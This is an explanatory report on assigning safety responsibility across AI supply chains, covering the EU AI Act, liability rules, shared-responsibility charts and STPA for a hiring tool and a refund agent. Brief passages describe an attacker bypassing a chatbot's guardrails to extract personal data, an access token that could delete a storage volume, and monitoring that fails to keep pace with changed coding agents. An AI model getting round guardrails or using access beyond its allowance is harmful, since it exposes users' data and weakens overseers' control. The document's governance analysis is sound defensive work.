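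Systems can also affect one another without anyone making a substantial modification. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's alarm system uses those estimates to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. The first vendor updates its software within limits it had already assessed. The alarm system now receives scores that differ from those its maker tested it with, so its performance may get worse even though nobody has changed it, which is an example of Leplat's asynchronous evolution. The hospital is best placed to notice because it runs both systems, but it may not know how either was tested.

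The original provider may not know that it has to cooperate. Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a supplier with thousands of customers may know little about how they use its product. However, a new provider that needs documents has a reason to ask for them.

### Excluding high-risk use

An original provider can avoid the cooperation duty in Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is reasonable for a small company that makes a general writing assistant and never meant to support its use in hiring. But a customer that ignores the restriction still becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must test it with no right under that paragraph to the original provider's help.

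Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough to keep a system from being classified as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an exclusion fails if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. A system may also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently ruling out high-risk uses. The guidelines were a consultation draft in May 2026, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

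Article 25(4) makes the exclusion less useful. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs, with no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. Schnurr therefore asks whether a supplier that avoids the duty through the exclusion could still have it under Article 25(4), and the July amendments did not settle this.

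Those amendments added AI models to the list of supplies that need a written agreement. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools does not cover open general-purpose models, even though a developer probably could not sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model. Article 53, by contrast, exempts developers of most open models from the duty to give builders documentation.

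### When a changed model has a new provider

A company that retrains somebody else's general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model. According to Schnurr, this happens under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines when the retraining significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

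Few application builders will come close to the computing threshold that would make them model providers. A firm that trains a large model further on several thousand CVs uses a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so it does not take on a model provider's duties. The threshold spares small firms from documenting a model they did not make, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. A little extra training can change how a model ranks applicants or make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The builder of a high-risk system still has to test for such effects because it is the provider of that system.

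### A hiring tool from start to finish

Suppose a firm with 12 employees builds a tool on another company's general-purpose model. The tool ranks job applicants by their CVs and suggests whom to reject. An employer buys it and follows most of its suggestions. The safety constraint is that an applicant must not rank lower because of ethnic origin. For simplicity, assume the high-risk rules already apply.

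The model's developer must give the firm documentation under Article 53, and the two need a written agreement under Article 25(4). The firm, not the developer, is the provider of the hiring tool because it sells the tool under its own name for a purpose on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The firm must look for bias in the data it uses, reduce the risk of discrimination, keep technical records and tell employers how to oversee the tool. It assesses its own compliance because the Act does not require an outside body to approve hiring software before sale.

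The firm can test the tool without knowing how the model works. It could invent 2,000 CVs and submit each one twice, once with a German-sounding name and once with a Turkish-sounding one. A language model's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next, so some CVs will pass with only one of their two names. If names make no difference, about half of these should pass with the German name and half with the Turkish one. If 140 CVs passed only with the German name and 60 only with the Turkish one, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million tests.

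The tool passes this test in spring and the employer starts using it. As the deployer, the employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, have a competent person oversee it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. In autumn, the developer replaces the model with a newer version, which ranks applicants with Turkish names lower. The firm has not changed its own code, and it may not know about the new version unless its contract requires notice.

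The employer sees who gets rejected, but it may have too few applicants to recognise a pattern. The firm could combine results from all its customers, as Workday might. But ethnic origin is a specially protected kind of personal data, and the firm may not have it. The Digital Omnibus lets providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias when nothing else will work, but forbids them to pass it to other parties. So an employer that has recorded applicants' ethnic origin cannot give the firm those records under this rule. The test with invented names avoids this problem, provided the firm repeats it every time the model changes.

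| Party | Its duty in this case | Can it observe the bias? | Can it correct the bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Inform and assist the firm | Can test the model on invented CVs, but does not normally see who gets a job | Retrain the model, which affects every customer |
| The firm | Test the tool, monitor it, correct it | Yes, if it repeats its tests | Hide names from the model, switch models, withdraw the tool |
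| Employer | Oversee and monitor the tool | Sees its own rejections, perhaps too few | Stop using the tool and reconsider the applicants |
| Rejected applicant | None | Usually sees only one rejection | Complain, or ask the employer for an explanation |

Suppose someone in the employer's personnel department notices the pattern. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the firm and the national authority without undue delay. The firm must correct the fault. It may also have to report the discrimination, normally within 15 days, because a serious incident under the Act can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not appear to require anyone to tell the model developer, who could fix the problem for every other hiring tool built on the same model.

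A national authority supervises the hiring tool, while the AI Office supervises the model. If the firm and the developer belonged to the same corporate group, the AI Office would normally supervise both. Bodies that enforce equality law can get the documents through the national authority, which must ask the companies for them if necessary. Anyone investigating the autumn update might therefore need records from two companies and help from three public bodies.

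### Legal duty and technical evidence

The employer may have to explain a rejection without knowing how the tool reached it. Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that the EU's rules often require an organisation to explain a decision when it lacks the evidence to do so. Company records often show an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds. If the developer has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to establish which version rejected the applicant.

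Suppliers could be required to provide this evidence under the Act. They owe documentation under Article 53 and assistance under Article 25, and the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of the cooperation and written-agreement duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April that negotiators had agreed to this change.

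The reply is more useful for general information than for explaining individual decisions. The firm can learn from documentation that a model handles foreign names badly, but not why the tool rejected a particular applicant on 14 October. To find that out, it needs an agreement that gives it version numbers, notice of updates and perhaps continued access to old versions. A firm of 12 people cannot easily negotiate special terms with a large developer. The AI Office may publish model contract terms that would help, but companies do not have to use them.

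Jankov and Piernot's criticism is also weaker for some of the evidence they list. The firm writes the prompts, sets the thresholds and chooses which documents the model sees, so it can record all of these. Detecting a pattern of discrimination doesn't require a full account of any single decision, because the test with swapped names compares only inputs and outputs. The gap is most serious for the rejected applicant, who wants to know about one decision and has no access to the tool.

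### What applies in December 2026

Some of these duties already apply. The table draws on the Digital Omnibus and, for the labelling and disclosure rules, on COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Model developers' documentation for builders | Since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and other transparency duties | Since 2 August 2026, with some extra time for marking AI-generated content |
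| Ban on systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of providers and deployers for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, including Article 25 | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as safety components | From 2 August 2028 |

The firm in the example therefore now has a right to basic documentation of a new model, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply to either the firm or the employer. EU equality law already forbids the employer to discriminate, whether or not it uses software.

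Some hiring tools may avoid the new duties for much longer. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, they will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A firm that sells its tool in November 2027 and then does not change its design could stay outside the rules. This saves firms from reassessing old products but also gives them a reason to put off improvements. It is unclear whether switching to a newer model would count as a significant change.

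The new ban on sexual images, which legislators added after the Grok affair, divides responsibility according to what each party can control. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for making such images, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly make them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. Someone who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo is not a deployer, because the Act imposes no deployer duties on purely personal use (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Criminal law has to deal with that person, but the AI Act still makes the provider responsible for safeguards, even when the user means harm.

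### Compensation from several companies

The AI Act mainly provides for fines and orders, not compensation. From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. It covers products that go on the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless.

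If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer.

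Suppose a chatbot toy teaches a child to light a match and the child is burned. The parents could sue the toy maker, and possibly the model developer if the model was a defective component, without having to establish which company should have added the missing filter. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if a company doesn't comply. This helps with the gap that Jankov and Piernot describe, but only once someone sues over a kind of damage the directive covers.

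The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It would not help the rejected job applicant, because it does not cover discrimination alone, and it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost business data. Where the directive does apply, it gives every company in the chain a reason to prevent the harm but does not specify how to divide the work, so each can still assume that another has tested the product.

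Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, put more emphasis on warnings between companies. It required both developers and deployers of systems used for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to give deployers documentation, and deployers had to assess the system's effects. A developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination had to tell the state's attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days. In the hiring example, the developer would have had to tell its other customers about a problem discovered at one employer. Colorado later postponed the law and began reworking it, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how to divide duties than as a guide to the state's current rules.

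## Assigning each safeguard before deployment

The EU AI Act requires companies along the supply chain to inform and help one another, but they still have to work out who will run each test, set each limit and read each alert. They can settle this in advance with a shared-responsibility chart, which lists the parts of a system and names a party for each. They can also use STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards, which starts from the harms and works back to the people and programs that could prevent them. A chart is much quicker to make, but a team can complete one and still leave a safeguard with nobody to operate it.

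### Shared-responsibility charts

The charts come from cloud computing. A company with its own data centre must secure everything in it. When the company moves to rented servers, some of those tasks pass to the cloud provider, and Microsoft publishes a diagram that shows customers which ones. Its version for AI has three layers: the platform (the model and the computers it runs on), the application around the model, and usage (what people do with the product). The division of tasks between provider and customer depends on what the customer buys.

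| What the customer buys | What Microsoft handles | What the customer handles |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure, for a model the customer supplies | The infrastructure | Security of the model, the data and the application |
| A ready-made model service, such as Azure OpenAI | The model and a built-in safety system | Security of the customer's own application and its use |
| A finished product, such as Copilot | The model and the application | How staff use the product, and the data they put in |

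Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products because they require the least expertise. This is reasonable for a company without AI engineers, but Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the advice because it sells one such product, Copilot.

A chart like this would have assigned PocketOS the right task but would not have saved its database. Microsoft lists identity and access under usage, which is the customer's layer, so PocketOS would have been responsible for guarding the access token. But PocketOS did not know that the token could delete a storage volume. The chart has no column for what each party needs to know or who has to tell them. It also has no dates. If the model developer replaces the model, the chart will still show the same assignments, even though the work they involve has changed.

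People can also call responsibility "shared" without dividing the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls securing AI agents "a shared responsibility" that requires deliberate choices from developers, deployers and users. This is true, but a shop that wants to use an agent cannot tell from it which choices it has to make.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, covers agents in its much more detailed *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). The framework has five layers and eight kinds of party, including data suppliers and providers of software for running agents. It includes some of the feedback that Microsoft's chart lacks. Model providers must publish and maintain version and vulnerability information, platform providers must notify customers of incidents, and users must report anomalies. A notice about a new version helps only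 if someone downstream is responsible for reading it and retesting, so a company that adopts the framework should name that person too.

CoSAI's main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, "to prevent overlaps". This rule would have settled who had to repair the broken signal in Leplat's steelworks. Applying it strictly to checks would remove useful backups, such as a second pilot. CoSAI does not apply the rule that strictly, since it gives the company that supplies the agent software primary responsibility for safety controls on an agent's tools and the application developer a supporting responsibility. This compromise is sensible if the two companies agree on what "supporting" involves.

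CoSAI's own example shows a weakness in dividing a system into components. An attacker bypasses a customer-service chatbot's guardrails and obtains personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider is accountable for containing the damage. The application developer is accountable for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation running the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it may access.

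Each component has one owner, but the access controls depend on the organisation's decision about what the chatbot may access. A developer who receives no list of permitted data may leave access open until the list arrives. The organisation may never send one because it assumes that the chatbot can reach only what it needs. Both can consider their own work finished while the database stays exposed.

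### Losses and hazards of a refund agent

Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide STPA into four steps. Suppose an online electronics retailer wants an AI agent to handle refunds. A model developer supplies the model, a builder makes the agent, and the retailer connects the agent to its orders and payment account. Customers write to the agent, which can look up their orders and send refunds. Customers may return goods within 30 days. The agent normally sends the refund once the goods reach the warehouse, but if an item is broken, it sends the refund immediately and the customer returns the item afterwards.

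An analyst begins with the losses that the people involved want to avoid. The retailer does not want to pay refunds it does not owe, and customers do not want to go without refunds they are due. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. This agent has at least two:

- The system has refunded more on an order than the retailer owes.
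- The system has not refunded money that the retailer owes.

"The model misreads the order" does not belong on this list because it is one possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas leave causes out at this stage so that analysts do not settle on the obvious ones and overlook the rest.

A safety constraint restates a hazard as a condition the system must meet. Here, the total refunded on an order must not exceed what the retailer owes the customer for it. The constraint does not specify which company will enforce it or how. The hazard of unpaid refunds also has to stay on the list, because an agent that refused every request would satisfy this constraint.

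### The control structure

The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The payment is at the bottom, the agent controls it, and the three companies control the agent in different ways. Leveson and Thomas then assign each controller its responsibilities, work out what it has to know to carry them out, and derive from that the feedback it needs.

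| Party | How it could enforce the constraint | What it needs to know | Where it could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow refund rules under pressure | How often the model gives in | Its own tests; reports from builders |
| Builder | Make the payment tool reject refunds that break the rules | Prices, delivery dates, returns and earlier refunds | The retailer's records |
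| Retailer | Set the rules, limit the payment account, review refunds | Which refunds went out and which goods came back | Payment and warehouse records |
| Customer | Report an overpayment | What the retailer owes | Bank statement and returns policy |

The retailer can learn a good deal about unpaid refunds from complaints but very little about excessive ones, because a customer still waiting for an €80 refund will complain, while one who receives €160 by mistake often will not. If the retailer judges the agent by complaints, the agent may seem to be doing well even as it overpays customers.

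### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst asks when each command in the diagram would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action, and the first three can occur with the command "pay a refund".

1. A controller does not act when it should. The agent does not pay a customer who returned the goods in time.
2. A controller acts when it should not. The agent pays a refund on an order it has already refunded.
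3. A controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. The agent pays for an unbroken item before the warehouse has received it.
4. A controller stops too soon or continues too long. This applies only to actions that last. Paying is over in a moment, but the retailer's permission for the agent to pay stays in force, and the retailer could leave it on for days after noticing a fault.

Leveson and Thomas say this list of types of unsafe action is provably complete, though an analyst can still miss an example within one of them. The same questions apply to the companies. The developer can change the model and the builder can put a model into service, so one unsafe action is for the builder to keep the agent running without new tests after the developer changes the model.

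In STPA, analysts may not cross an unsafe action off the list because another safeguard would catch it. They consider the worst case, in which the other safeguard is missing or does not work. This rule is valuable where several companies share control, because the builder has to find out what the retailer would notice about a double refund, and how, instead of assuming that the retailer will catch it.

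### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. In three scenarios for the refund agent, responsibilities are missing or overlap without coordination.

On Monday a customer reports that an €80 pair of headphones arrived broken, and a retailer's AI agent refunds it. On Thursday the customer makes the same complaint in a new chat. The agent looks up the order, which is still marked "delivered" because the retailer keeps refunds in a separate payment record, and pays again. The builder had assumed that the retailer's payment account would reject a second refund, while the retailer had assumed that the builder's tool would look for an earlier one. Leveson and Thomas warn of this "diffusion of responsibility" where controllers act on the same process without communicating. To find such a gap, an analyst should ask each company to point to its own check, because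 both could sincerely say yes if asked only whether a check exists.

In the second scenario, the customer is supposed to send back the broken headphones. Before the retailer bought the agent, the clerk who approved such refunds also kept a list and chased late returns. This was never in the clerk's job description, so the retailer did not mention it to the builder. The warehouse still records what arrives, but the diagram has no arrow from the warehouse to anyone who compares its records with the refunds. If the agent pays 200 of these refunds a month and one customer in ten keeps a working €80 item, the retailer loses €1,600 a month. A chart could list an owner for the agent, for payments and for the warehouse without showing this gap, because none of those roles includes checking returns against refunds.

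In the third scenario, the developer replaces the model with a version that is more likely to accept customers' claims without proof. The old version paid 3,000 refunds a month, of which ten were wrong. The new one pays 3,090, of which 100 are wrong. At an average of €60, the extra refunds cost €5,400 a month. But the total has risen by only 3 percent, which the retailer could easily attribute to the season. The developer cannot see the retailer's orders, so it does not know the refunds are wrong. The builder sees no error messages because its software is working. The retailer does not know the model has changed.

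Capping the total refunded on an order at its price would prevent the double payment but none of these 90 refunds, since each is within the price. To prevent those, the builder must not put a new model into service until the agent has passed its refund tests again. The builder therefore needs notice of the change and the right to stay on the old version while it tests.

| Gap | Who could take the job | What another party must supply |
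|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the same order twice | The builder adds a check to the payment tool | The retailer gives the tool access to its refund records |
| Nobody chases broken items that customers keep | The retailer's returns staff | The builder sends a daily list of refunds paid in advance |
| A new model goes into service untested | The builder repeats its refund tests | The developer gives notice and keeps the old version available |

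An ordinary responsibility chart doesn't include the last column. Each job depends on information or access from another company, and the analysis produces a specific request to make of that company.

### Missing owners in AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems, including a tool for predicting infections in premature babies and an image generator. They found that the steps worked with a few adaptations and wrote a guide for people with no training in system safety. One benefit they report is a traceable chain from each harm to the people who can reduce it. Later studies have used this kind of analysis to find gaps in such chains.

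Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They reconstructed the company's controls from AI developers' public documents and from regulations, using STPA and two related methods. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

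- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI
- reporting incidents

The documents also named someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that real companies may have people in these jobs without saying so. That caution is fair, but it applies less to the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because these correspond to legal duties and outsiders should be able to check who performs them.

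They also describe a version of the untested model update. When a company upgrades its coding agent, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitoring may still be designed for the old model. This can happen even within a single company, where one manager could order new tests.

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues at the University of York (2023) draw a diagram that links each person, organisation and AI system to its tasks. Reviewers then check the tasks against a list of prompts, such as "missing", "duplicated", "misassigned" and "overloaded". The last two catch faults that are easy to miss on a chart, because a task may have exactly one owner who is in no position to do it.

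The main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software kept changing its classification of the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and lost the information about her path each time, so it warned the safety driver too late. The driver was distracted and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. The driver was formally responsible for stepping in when the software failed. But Uber had made that job harder by switching off an automatic braking system, doing little to monitor whether its drivers were paying attention, and underestimating how far people come to trust automation. A reviewer considering whether the driver was "overloaded" before the tests began would have had good reason to ask whether one person could do the job for hours at a time.

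*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, describes the York team's own project, a tool that predicts complications in people with diabetes. Nobody had the job of gathering suitable training data for it. Clinics had collected the records to treat patients, and developers later reused them. The data contained about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from highly deprived ones. About 15 percent of the values were missing for the more deprived group, compared with 5 percent for the less deprived group. No individual doctor had done anything wrong, and correcting one doctor's record-keeping would have made almost no difference. The researchers gave the AI developer the new task of compensating for the bias because it had the skills to do so.

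They also consider RACI charts too coarse for an AI supply chain. These charts record who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The diabetes data supports this criticism, since a chart can assign only the tasks that somebody has thought to list.

People outside a project may notice tasks that its managers do not. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied software that helps a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. A contractor built it, a manager at the city commissioned it, and caseworkers make the final decisions. The city's public register describes the software and the complaints procedure. The researchers mapped the system with eight people from the city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. Their contributions revealed hazards that the register alone did not, including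 people's inability to contest a wrongful decision. A chart of safeguards could have missed this problem, because the existence of a complaints procedure would have been enough to complete the entry.

### Boundaries, secrecy and evidence

An STPA covers only what the analyst puts in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. That is practical for an aircraft manufacturer, but for an AI product it could lead each company to end its analysis at the edge of its own part of the system, where problems with shared control are most likely.

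Leveson and Thomas illustrate the danger with a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When people took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as designed. A rental company analysing its cars, or a ferry operator analysing its ships, could easily have overlooked the other's vehicles.

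The best protection is to write down what lies outside the boundary and what the analysis assumes about it, then show this to the parties concerned. In the refund example, the builder would write "we assume the retailer's account rejects second refunds" and send it to the retailer, who could quickly correct it. Bringing in outsiders also helps, as it did in the Dutch city, though whoever chooses them may still leave out relevant people. De Troya and colleagues left out the software's developers because their main subject was the register, and they consulted advocates for citizens instead of benefit claimants themselves.

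Companies may also refuse to reveal how their controls work. Carlucci and colleagues expected this to be a serious obstacle but found enough public material to identify plausible hazards. They could not tell whether those hazards occur in practice, because that would require internal records, such as how long staff take to respond to an alert. They propose that companies publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. Without such an arrangement, an analyst can still record that the information is missing. For example, if the builder cannot find out how the developer announces new versions, it knows that it should not rely on an announcement.

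The evidence that STPA prevents accidents is weaker than the evidence that it finds hazards. Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. In some of them, the system had already had an accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA found the cause. These blind comparisons are the most persuasive evidence because the analysts could not work backwards from the accident. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and they support their claim by citing presentations at MIT's own workshops. Finding more scenarios also prevents accidents only if somebody acts on them.

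The AI studies have the same limitation, since they report hazards and gaps rather than accidents avoided. The York researchers say that a trial of their diagrams on a real safety case is still to come. Measuring accidents directly would be hard because serious ones are rare and no two products are alike. It would be more feasible to plant ten faults in a refund agent's design, such as a missing check or an unannounced update, and have one team look for them with a responsibility chart and another with STPA. This would at least show whether the extra work finds more of the gaps that matter.

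The amount of work is a burden for a small firm. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their hazards because they lack the data, and a builder with a dozen staff would not know which of 50 findings to fix first. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive and describes a tool that uses language models to do part of it. The tool's developers then ran STPA on it and found, among other hazards, that it could attribute two of its documents to different model versions without anyone noticing. Automation may make the analysis manageable, but it adds another model that somebody has to track.

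### Separate companies without a common manager

Someone has to put even a perfect analysis into effect. In Leveson and Thomas's handbook, engineers identify the controllers and then assign responsibilities to them, which works when a manufacturer is designing an aircraft's brakes. But the retailer in the refund example cannot assign responsibilities to the model developer, and may not even know its name. This is an extreme case of the distance that Faverge blamed for trouble between departments. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, say that their framework does not yet fully address systems "where no single controller exists".

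Companies can use contracts to handle part of a manager's job. The builder could ask the developer for notice of new versions and promise the retailer that it will test them. But each contract covers only two companies, which is why CoSAI warns that isolated contracts leave blind spots. Suppose the retailer's contract requires the builder to give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, but the developer's standard terms give the builder only 14. The builder cannot meet that requirement, and the retailer will not discover this by reading its own contract. Someone has to compare the two contracts, and only the builder is a party to both.

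A small builder that cannot change the developer's terms can choose another developer, keep its own copy of an openly available model, or run its refund tests every night to detect model changes the developer doesn't announce. Nightly tests cost money and catch a change only after it has happened, but a day of bad refunds costs far less than months of them, and the builder can run the tests without anyone's permission.

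Regulators can require terms that a small company could not negotiate. The EU AI Act, for example, requires written agreements between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so those rules are unlikely to help the retailer much. An insurer might be more useful. Before covering losses from an agent, it could ask who tests new model versions and refuse to accept "the supplier" as an answer. Because it would see claims from many retailers, it could also notice a bad update when each retailer had attributed the extra refunds to a busy month.

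Technical limits are the safeguards that depend least on agreement between the companies. The retailer could pay refunds from a separate account and put €6,000 into it each morning. It then cannot lose more than €6,000 in a day through that account, whatever the developer, the builder and the agent do. The limit, like an access token that cannot delete storage, works even if the retailer has misunderstood what the other companies are doing.

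As the list of hazards shows, the limit can also block valid refunds. If a faulty batch of headphones produces 150 valid claims of €80 in one day, the account will run out after 75, and the other 75 customers will not get the money the retailer owes them. The retailer therefore needs an alert when the account runs low and an employee who can add money, including at weekends. It would also be wise to tell the builder about the limit, because otherwise the agent may keep promising refunds that it can no longer pay.
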